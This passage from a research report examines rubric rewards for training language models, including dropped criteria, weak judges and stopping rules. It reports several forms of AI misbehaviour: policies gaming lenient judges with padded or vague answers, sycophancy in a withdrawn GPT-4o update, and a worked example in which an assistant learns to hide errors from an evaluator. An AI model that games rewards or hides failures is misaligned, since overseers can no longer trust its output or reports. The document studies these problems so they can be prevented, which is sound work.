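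*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* assumes that criteria are signs of one hidden quality, so a response that is better on that quality is more likely to meet each criterion. For each group of responses, its method judges only the criteria expected to be most informative. When it judged half the criteria, the resulting policies met about 73.4% of the full rubrics' criteria on average, as good as ordinary GRPO with every criterion judged. The same method reached 74.6% when it judged every criterion, so halving the list lowered the result by about a point. Judging a random half lowered ordinary GRPO's average by 2.3 points. Each figure comes from a single training run per dataset.

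This does not show that developers can permanently drop half of a rubric. The method chooses criteria again for each group, so it does not exclude any kind of criterion in advance. It also skips criteria to save money, whereas developers often drop the ones a judge handles badly.

The paper's checks suggest that the criteria were only partly interchangeable. The estimated hidden quality explained 73 to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, but criteria that barely depended on each other could also pass this check. Predicting a missing verdict from the others is a more informative test. When one response met a criterion and another failed it, the verdicts on the remaining criteria ranked the two correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper suggests modelling several hidden qualities when a rubric contains explicit trade-offs.

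Training can also break the link between a sign and the quality it indicates. If citations stand in for accuracy, for example, the policy can learn to add citations to careless answers, and the correlation that justified dropping the accuracy criterion disappears.

When points are added up, a response can neglect an important criterion and make up for it with credit for easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore groups criteria that must hold together and awards a group's points only if a response meets all of them. In the medical rubric, a group could contain the cause, the emergency warning and the ban on false claims, worth 10 points together. Response A would then earn only the 2 points for the dose, and its score would fall from 0.53 to 0.13, while B would stay at 0.87. But A would get all 10 points if the judge missed its false claim or if the ban were dropped from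 the group.

The full rubric is only a proxy for quality. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that rubric scores on the legal tasks in JudgmentBench had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons between responses. If the survey's figures are right, a shorter rubric for those tasks could closely match the full one's scores and still be a poor guide to which answer is better.

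### Weaker incentives for the measured part

Sometimes a dropped criterion measures a part of quality that no remaining criterion can stand in for. Developers could then keep training on the others, but less intensively. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, reached a similar conclusion about pay. They start from a dispute over paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. The tests measured basic skills, and opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

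For a teacher who does not mind risk and already does some of both kinds of teaching, the best payment per unit of measured work is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value of a little more basic teaching, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more higher-level teaching. $C_{12}$ measures the degree to which more work on one raises the teacher's cost of extra work on the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the cost of extra higher-level teaching rises. Suppose $B_1$ is 3 and $B_2$ is 4. If the two kinds of work do not interact, the best payment for basic teaching is 3. If they help each other and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is −0.5, it rises to 5. If they compete, it falls to 1 at a ratio of 0.5 and to zero at 0.75, so an employer can do best by not paying for useful work even when it can measure that work perfectly.

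Another of their examples is a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality is best. This holds only if the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

For a policy, the nearest equivalent of unpaid work is what it already does before training on the rubric. If the original model rarely makes false medical claims, a developer has a reason to train gently on the dose criterion so that this behavior is preserved. If the model makes such claims constantly, gentle training will preserve a bad habit. Developers can train more gently by stopping sooner, strengthening the penalty for drifting from the reference model, or lowering the weights of the measured criteria that compete most with the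 dropped ones. Halving every weight would not make training gentler, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider restricting what workers may do and giving the hard-to-measure tasks to different people. Developers could likewise restrict the model's responses, for example with a fixed word limit in place of an unreliable criterion on length. They could also separate the tasks, using rubric rewards only on prompts where the judge can assess everything that matters, such as dose calculations, and training open-ended advice in another way. This separation is less complete than dividing work between two people, because training on dose calculations changes the same model that gives the advice.

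### Stopping before gains turn into losses

In the recommendation example, the ideal moment to stop is when all four attributes equal 5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under general conditions, as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. That point is hard to find without measuring the true reward.

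In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) represent each reward as a direction in a space of possible policies. Training on a proxy reward first moves the policy in roughly the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a limit on what any policy can do, training turns and continues along that limit, which may lower the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids and trees.

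Their stopping rule needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. As a rough guide, if all criteria could vary independently, the angle between the full medical rubric and the version without three criteria would be 44 degrees, and training would stop when gains fell to 70% of the greatest rate. With only the length criterion missing, the angle would be 9 degrees and training would stop at 15%. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up 10 to 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against a fall in any true reward within the angle.

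Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from where it started. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, say that hacking has occurred when optimising a proxy leaves the true reward below that of a base policy, provided that the two rewards were positively correlated under that policy. If the correlation is $r$, they prove that

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

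Each $\Delta$ is a change in average reward from the base policy, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under that policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the distribution of responses has moved. It is 1 if the new policy produces only responses from a particular half of the base policy's output, and 4 if it produces only responses from a particular fifth. The bound does not cover responses that the base policy could never have produced.

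Suppose the base policy meets each medical criterion half the time, independently of the others, and training raises the average score on the shorter rubric by 0.85 standard deviations. The table gives the guaranteed change on the full rubric, also in standard deviations.

| Criteria dropped | Correlation with the full rubric | Guarantee if $\chi^2 = 1$ | Guarantee if $\chi^2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
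| Length | 0.99 | +0.71 | +0.55 |
| False claims, circumstances and length | 0.72 | +0.22 | −0.76 |

The negative figure means only that the theorem no longer rules out a loss. A shorter rubric can therefore be good enough for modest training but too weak for a longer run. Developers who drop criteria can use this result more easily than most, because they still have the full rubric. They can measure $r$ by asking experts to apply both versions to a sample of the base policy's responses.

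GRPO already penalises drift, usually with KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for $\chi^2$ divergence instead because it penalises very unusual responses much more heavily. In their language-model test, where a larger reward model supplied the "true" score, the base policy scored 16.37 and unrestricted training lowered this to 9.16. Training reached 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the $\chi^2$ penalty, a difference too small to show which is better. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition by training against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy.

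Staying close to the base policy works best when that policy is already good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that when it isn't, a strong penalty for moving away from it limits how much the policy can improve, while a weak one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors.

### Changing the objective during training

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person change the objective at regular intervals. Each time, the person includes the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility an attribute would bring in the current state for the resources it uses. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value $s$ is $1/(2s)$. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the objective should contain the first pair. If the robot raises revenue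 and engagement to 6, the other two fall to about 3.7. Their sensitivity is then higher (0.13 compared with 0.08), so the person swaps the pairs.

Theorem 3 shows that a small enough step on such an objective raises true utility whenever it raises the proxy. Repeating such steps steadily improves true utility until the most sensitive omitted attributes matter as much as the included ones. In the example, this happens when all four attributes equal 5, which is also the best possible state.

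The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. The robot must also be efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute missing from its objective only when that raises one the objective includes. Otherwise, it could destroy much diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off immediately. A language model may not be efficient in this sense, since training can damage an unscored ability without improving a scored one.

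For a rubric, the result supports leaving out criteria that the policy already meets reliably and restoring them if performance slips. Training could focus on the dose while false claims are rare, then restore the criterion for false claims when they become more common. But someone has to notice the change, which requires assessing attributes that are missing from the objective. Occasional expert checks could do this for a criterion that is too expensive to judge at every step. If neither experts nor any available judge can recognise the false claims, nobody will know when to restore the criterion.

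## What trained models do with missing and misjudged criteria

A shorter rubric may rank some policies in the wrong order, as theorems can show, but only experiments can show whether training finds those policies. The most direct experiment is in *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same policy with the same judge, once on every criterion and once on only the criteria that the judge applied consistently. The filtered reward produced the better policy, even though the final test used the full rubric. But the filter removed few criteria, and it selected them separately for each group of responses, so it never removed a criterion permanently. The other evidence is less direct and comes from judges that made mistakes and from rubrics that omitted criteria for reasons unrelated to the judge.

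### Training without the criteria a judge applies inconsistently

In this experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B judged every response five times on each criterion. If the verdicts on a single response keep changing, an apparent difference between two responses may be noise too. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between two verdicts on the same response. The share of the variation in the five-verdict averages that reflects stable differences between responses is

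$$\rho = \frac{5\phi}{1+4\phi}$$

A $\phi$ of 0.5 gives a $\rho$ of 0.83, and a $\phi$ of 0.1 gives 0.36. The method drops a criterion for a group of responses if it estimates less than a 55% probability that $\rho$ is at least one half. It always keeps criteria that have a weight of 8 or more or for which it has too little evidence.

The table gives scores on the full rubric, in percent. PRBench is a set of finance and law tasks with rubrics by experts.

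| Criteria in the reward | HealthBench | PRBench, easier tasks | PRBench, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.2 | 39.6 | 18.7 |
| Filtered, default threshold | 49.7 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Filtered, stricter threshold (12 to 26% dropped) | 44.6 | 39.5 | 18.5 |
| As many dropped as at the default, but at random and permanently | 43.1 | 38.9 | 12.3 |

Permanently deleting random criteria did worse than deleting none, so the choice of criteria mattered more than having fewer of them. The stricter filter also did worse than no filter, probably because it discarded useful criteria along with noisy ones. The filter helped most when the judge was set to reason least before its verdicts, which is consistent with the filter working by removing noise.

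GPT-OSS-120B graded both the training responses and these tests, but human experts also preferred the filtered policy. Without knowing which policy had written which answer, they chose the filtered policy's answer on 72 of 100 health questions and the other policy's on 9. On finance and law questions, the split was 79 to 18.

A second check, on PRBench, is less convincing. The judge's agreement with experts rose from 72% to 96% once the filter could drop verdicts, but the filter dropped only 15% of them. Even if every dropped verdict had been wrong, about 13 points of error should have remained among the rest, and the paper reports fewer than 3. The experts labelled the items separately for the two methods, with an extra "drop" option for the filter, so some of the improvement probably comes from the difference in labelling.

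The filter also measures the judge's consistency, not its accuracy. When Yin and colleagues made the judge's output deterministic, its verdicts became more stable but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. A judge that always mistakes a citation for proof would give stable verdicts that clearly separate responses, so the filter would keep the criterion on false claims.

### When the judge credits what is not there

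Mahmoud and colleagues tracked what a policy learns from this kind of mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. They trained on each set once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated how much of their weight all three members of a reference panel rejected.

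| Training judge | New credit rejected, medicine | New credit rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the medical policy's apparent learning late in training under the weak judge was therefore not real. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points, so using a more capable policy did not avoid the problem.

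These percentages cover only new credits. Real gains become rarer as training goes on, so random changes in the judge's verdicts could make up a growing share of new credits even if the policy had not learned to exploit the judge. The flat rates under the strong judge are evidence against that explanation, as are the scores on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The weak-judge policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the strong-judge policy finished at 0.316. Training with the weak judge still improved the score overall, although the score declined over more than half of the training period.

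GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 mistaken credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and how often to take it, and the response gives only the dose |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to call an ambulance, and the response says the symptoms can be serious |
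| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning about kidney damage, and the response mentions side effects |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both made the three kinds in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. A judge doesn't need medical knowledge to avoid any of the three kinds. A developer who drops only the criteria that require expertise, such as the one on false claims, would therefore leave many exploitable errors in the reward.

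Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion, while leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only general remarks were deleted, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content therefore lowered the credit rate by only 11 points more than removing general remarks. GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left in part of the required content, which would make the judges look worse than they are, but it would have had to do so very often to explain rates this high.

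In one of the paper's cases, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule differs by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines vary between regions and gives no schedule, but it still gets the credit. Under GRPO, a response like this can receive as much reward as one that asks the question, or more if its vague wording also gets credit on other criteria.

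### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can get worse even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, if the rubric omits or barely rewards something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong judge. Their panel of three models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of them when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% of them when it didn't.

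The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' contents probably explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, including just 3.6% for those that required the judge to check whether statements were true. (In this report's invented medical rubric, the ban on false claims alone carries 27%.) During training, the share of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. The average response grew from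 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the longer answers made more claims, more of which were wrong.

The same policy did less badly on HealthBench prompts, where the rubric-free judges' overall rating fell by 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42.

These results call for caution, partly because each configuration had one training run. No people compared the two policies' answers, although the panel's members had agreed reasonably well with experts on individual criteria in other data. The rubric-free judges' instructions named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to pay special attention to factual errors, which may have biased them against long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second policy on rubrics with more weight on correctness, so the link between the rubrics' contents and the policy's decline is a correlation. Nobody showed that these rubrics had ever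 contained more criteria on correctness, or that anyone had removed such criteria because a judge could not assess them. The result therefore shows what can happen when a quality has, for any reason, little weight in the reward.

### Missing criteria or the way points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal but disputes the explanation. After training, its Qwen3-4B policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Most of the fall came early, and in a repeat of the training the score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which requires a referral that is not buried in text.

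The paper attributes the problem to adding up points, and the incentive to collect easy points was measurable before any training. In edited versions of the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases, naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it.

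The experiments then changed how the criteria combine and left their wording alone.

| Reward | Held-out physician criteria | HealthBench's own criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |

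Grouping recovered about a third of the loss on the physician criteria. Shortening the answers recovered almost none, so length alone probably did not make them worse.

This is good evidence that the sum does harm, but it doesn't rule out the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues, because about two thirds of the loss remained after grouping. The paper also says that no criterion in its medical rubrics forbids burying the decision or adding a needless test, so criteria were missing. Its full method adds a clause to each group naming a failure that voids the credit, which gained another 2.3 points. Both problems probably contribute, and dropping criteria could worsen both. If a developer deletes the ban on false claims, the penalty disappears, and the points for causes, warnings and doses make up more of the remaining score.

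### Which harm is worse

In the two medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the rubric-free overall rating fell by 2.26 points on the 7-point scale with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. If the difference between judges roughly measures the harm from misjudged criteria, that harm made up 58% of the weak-judge decline in medicine and 81% in science. The rest would come from the rubric's gaps and the strong judge's own mistakes.

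With a weak judge, misjudged criteria did more damage than missing ones, which is the best argument for dropping criteria. A developer who cannot afford a better judge may do less harm by removing a criterion than by rewarding the policy for appearing to meet it. The improvement over the noisy reward in *RAR²* also supports this.

But the comparison doesn't show that dropping criteria would have worked as well as using the strong judge, because both runs kept every criterion. The strong judge made the criteria usable, whereas dropping them would have replaced the harm of misjudged criteria with the harm of missing ones. As the error-rate derivation showed, a criterion with random errors can still be useful. Dropping a criterion is easiest to defend when the policy is visibly exploiting it and neither new wording nor a better judge helps. Many of the errors in the table above look repairable,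 since an author can split a compound requirement or state exactly what a response must say.

### Dropping criteria at random and restoring them

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes dropping criteria during training to prevent gaming. Each training step leaves out a new random part of each prompt's rubric, and all responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria. Every evaluation uses the full rubric.

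GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive model, regularly graded the policy on prompts from other datasets. Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together at first. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, Sonnet's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Late in the science run, every response hit the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists.

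The next table gives averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. False credit is the share of criteria that the training judge passed and the stronger judge rejected.

| Share dropped at each step | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: false credit | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
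| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout reduced the gaming but did not stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half of the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none.

Dropping criteria temporarily and at random differs from deleting them because every criterion still influences the policy. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria at random multiplies a response's expected advantage by $1-f$ and does not change its sign. In the medical example, response B earns 5 more points than response A on the full rubric. If each criterion counts half the time, B leads by 2.5 points on average. If the developer permanently removes the criteria on false claims,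 circumstances and length, A leads by 2 points at every step.

Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout works because a shortcut aimed at one criterion no longer reliably raises the score, while a response that is better in many ways usually still scores well. They offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. Block dropout, a variant that drops similar criteria together, fits this idea. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing and each is dropped independently half of the time, all three are absent in only one step in eight. Dropping them as a block removes all three in half of the steps. Block dropout did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons the paper reports.

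The gains are uncertain, however, because nearly every configuration had only one run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine with half of the criteria dropped, which had two. One averaged 26.2%, three points above the run without dropout, and the other averaged 23.1%, which is no gain. Whether block dropout looks better than ordinary dropout for that policy also depends on which of these two runs is used.

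Together with *RAR²*, this covers three of the four ways to drop criteria. Dropping criteria temporarily helped, whether they were chosen at random or because their verdicts were unstable, while permanently dropping random criteria hurt. Neither paper tests the fourth way, permanently removing the criteria that a judge handles badly, which is what a developer does by deleting them from a rubric.

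### Changing the rubric instead of shortening it

If gaps and loose wording in the rubric cause the harm, fixing them should reduce it. Fan and Yoon revise the rubric as the policy trains. Their judge gives credit for a criterion only to the extent that the response contains the required content and supports it. After each training stage, the method raises the weights of the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, and a model rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel and a separate review finds the original requirement intact.

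With Qwen3-4B, revising the rubric during training raised the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO on a fixed rubric and 8.8 with no training. Keeping the wording and weights fixed lowered the score by 3.2 points, and removing the checks on evidence lowered it by 1.2. Training from scratch on the final rubric gave only 9.0, so the benefit seems to have come from adjusting the rubric to the policy's current mistakes, not from ending up with a better rubric. However, each result comes from one run, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 without revising the rubric. The method did beat Dr. GRPO on the same test with two other policies.

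In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repair the rubric before training starts. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but is still bad, and a second model confirms the defect. A third revises the rubric until the response no longer gets full marks. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia passes. The revised rubric catches the error. Revision barely lengthened the rubrics, with the average on one benchmark rising from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

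They then trained three policies on 2,000 real user queries and compared the repaired rubrics with four other kinds of generated rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness that adjusts for length, was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on repaired ones. Repairing the rubrics helped the stronger Qwen3-4B much less, with a win rate of 41.7% for unrepaired rubrics and 42.4% for repaired ones. GPT-4.1 graded these tests and the related GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics, so some of the advantage may come from preferences the two models share. Still, this is some of the better evidence that gaps in a rubric affect the trained policy, because the criteria changed while the queries, judge and training method stayed the same.

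### Whether unscored qualities improve anyway

A model that learns to answer better in some respects can also improve in others, which is some reason to think that gaps in the criteria matter less. Mehta and colleagues, for example, reported transfer gains for their rubrics. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, policies trained on science rubrics with an ordinary weighted sum also improved on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond, from 41.1% to 44.7% for the smaller model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the larger one.

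Yet science training with the same kind of reward also lowered the paper's measure of appropriateness by 11.2 points. The measure fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Unlike the ability to answer science questions, restraint about what to include did not carry over to a new test. This may be because the reward favored adding material, even though this made the answers less focused. The paper gives no explanation for the rise in writing.

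Results from training models to behave well are similarly mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, which is quite different from advising someone. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

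Neither source reports training on a rubric with missing criteria, but their findings make it risky to rely on a model generalising to the dropped ones. Training on a short list of checkable features seems closer to training on cases like the test than to teaching a model why something matters. A quality the rubric doesn't score can also be harder to preserve than in those experiments, because the reward may favour its opposite. A developer can measure whether the quality is preserved by having people grade a sample of responses on the dropped criteria before and after training.

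### Cases outside rubric training

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated evaluations and a trial with users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

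The new reward weakened an old safeguard, much as extra points for completeness can outweigh a small penalty for errors. Nobody had dropped a criterion because a judge could not assess it. Still, the case shows that a large laboratory can miss a decline in a quality it cares about when none of its measurements cover it.

Software allows a cleaner comparison between what a program can check and what people want. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or had poor formatting or code quality. Fixing a passing solution would have taken a developer 20 to 30 minutes on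 average.

For a March 2026 follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked maintainers of three projects to review code by newer agents that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected human code that their projects had accepted. METR did not study how the agents were trained, so the gap may be due as much to lack of context as to test-based rewards. Either way, a developer who used only those tests as a reward would give full reward to a lot of code that maintainers do not want.

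British family doctors provide a human parallel to dropping criteria. The National Health Service pays practices partly according to quality indicators, and in 2014 it stopped paying for 12 of those indicators in England. For *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (2018), Minchin and colleagues examined records from 2,819 English practices. Performance fell immediately on all 12 indicators and changed little on six that still carried payments. The largest fall was 62 percentage points, in records of lifestyle advice to patients with high blood pressure. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12 points.

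Laboratory results enter a patient's record automatically, but a doctor has to type in that a conversation took place. Lifestyle advice may therefore have fallen in the records partly because doctors stopped recording advice they still gave. Doctors had been paid for recording advice, so the old figures may also have overstated how much patients received. After the payments ended, it was no longer possible to tell from the records how much advice doctors still gave.

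## The scalable oversight argument for improving the judge

A developer whose judge misapplies a criterion can drop the criterion, reword it or improve the judge. The general case for improving the judge comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models whose work the supervisor cannot fully evaluate unaided. Three proposals from 2018 shaped this research. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, models answer those, and a new model learns from the combined result. Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate a model's work with help from models trained on easier tasks. All three try to extend what the evaluator can check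 without changing the requirements.

Applied to rubrics, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reward can separate only those responses that the evaluator can tell apart.
2. Training follows the reward, so the policy learns to produce what looks good to the evaluator.
3. As policies improve, more of what matters lies beyond a fixed evaluator.
4. Fitting the criteria to the evaluator therefore narrows the aim just when breadth matters most, and developers should put their effort into extending the evaluator instead.

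### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The first two steps sound almost true by definition, but their consequences are less obvious. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked them out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for people who compare a model's actions without seeing everything it did. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened from what they observed, and tends to prefer the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good an outcome looks, which may differ from how good it is.

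In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads only the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message −2, a failure with the message suppressed −4, and not trying 0. Installation succeeds half the time. When the log is empty, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, which gives the log an expected value of −1.

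| Action | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors suppressed | 0 | 1.5 |
| Do not install | 0 | −1 |

Training on this evaluator's choices would teach the assistant to hide its errors. If the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, the evaluator would prefer an error message to an empty log, and the assistant would no longer have an incentive to hide errors. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the learned policy switched behaviour exactly where their theory predicted.

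"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the reference, the evaluator overestimates it more on average and it looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less than the reference but it is actually worse. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next step. Neither definition refers to the model's intentions.

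At least one of these failures must occur whenever training produces a policy that looks best without being best, compared with a policy that is best without looking it. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value as it looks to the evaluator. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for it. That requires a higher $E^+$ (deceptive inflation) or a lower $E^-$ (overjustification). The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.

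### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Developers could also leave the evaluator as it is and correct for its beliefs when they interpret its feedback. Lang and colleagues asked what this could achieve if the developers knew those beliefs exactly. Let $G$ be the true value of each possible sequence of events, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be the operation that averages values over the evaluator's beliefs after each observation. Another objective $\tilde{G}$ fits the feedback equally well exactly when

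$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbf{B}G' = 0$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$, like $G$, must be a sum of rewards for individual states. If the only such $G'$ is zero, the feedback determines the true objective, because adding a constant does not change which policy is best. Otherwise some ambiguity remains however much feedback the developers collect.

The installation example remains ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The feedback therefore determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. An objective that places a huge value on success with suppressed errors, and correspondingly less on ordinary success, fits the feedback equally well, and training on it would still lead the assistant to hide failures. The ambiguity disappears in another example, where the assistant can turn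 on detailed logs that the evaluator dislikes reading. In four simulated settings, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The theory had predicted ambiguity in one of those three, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

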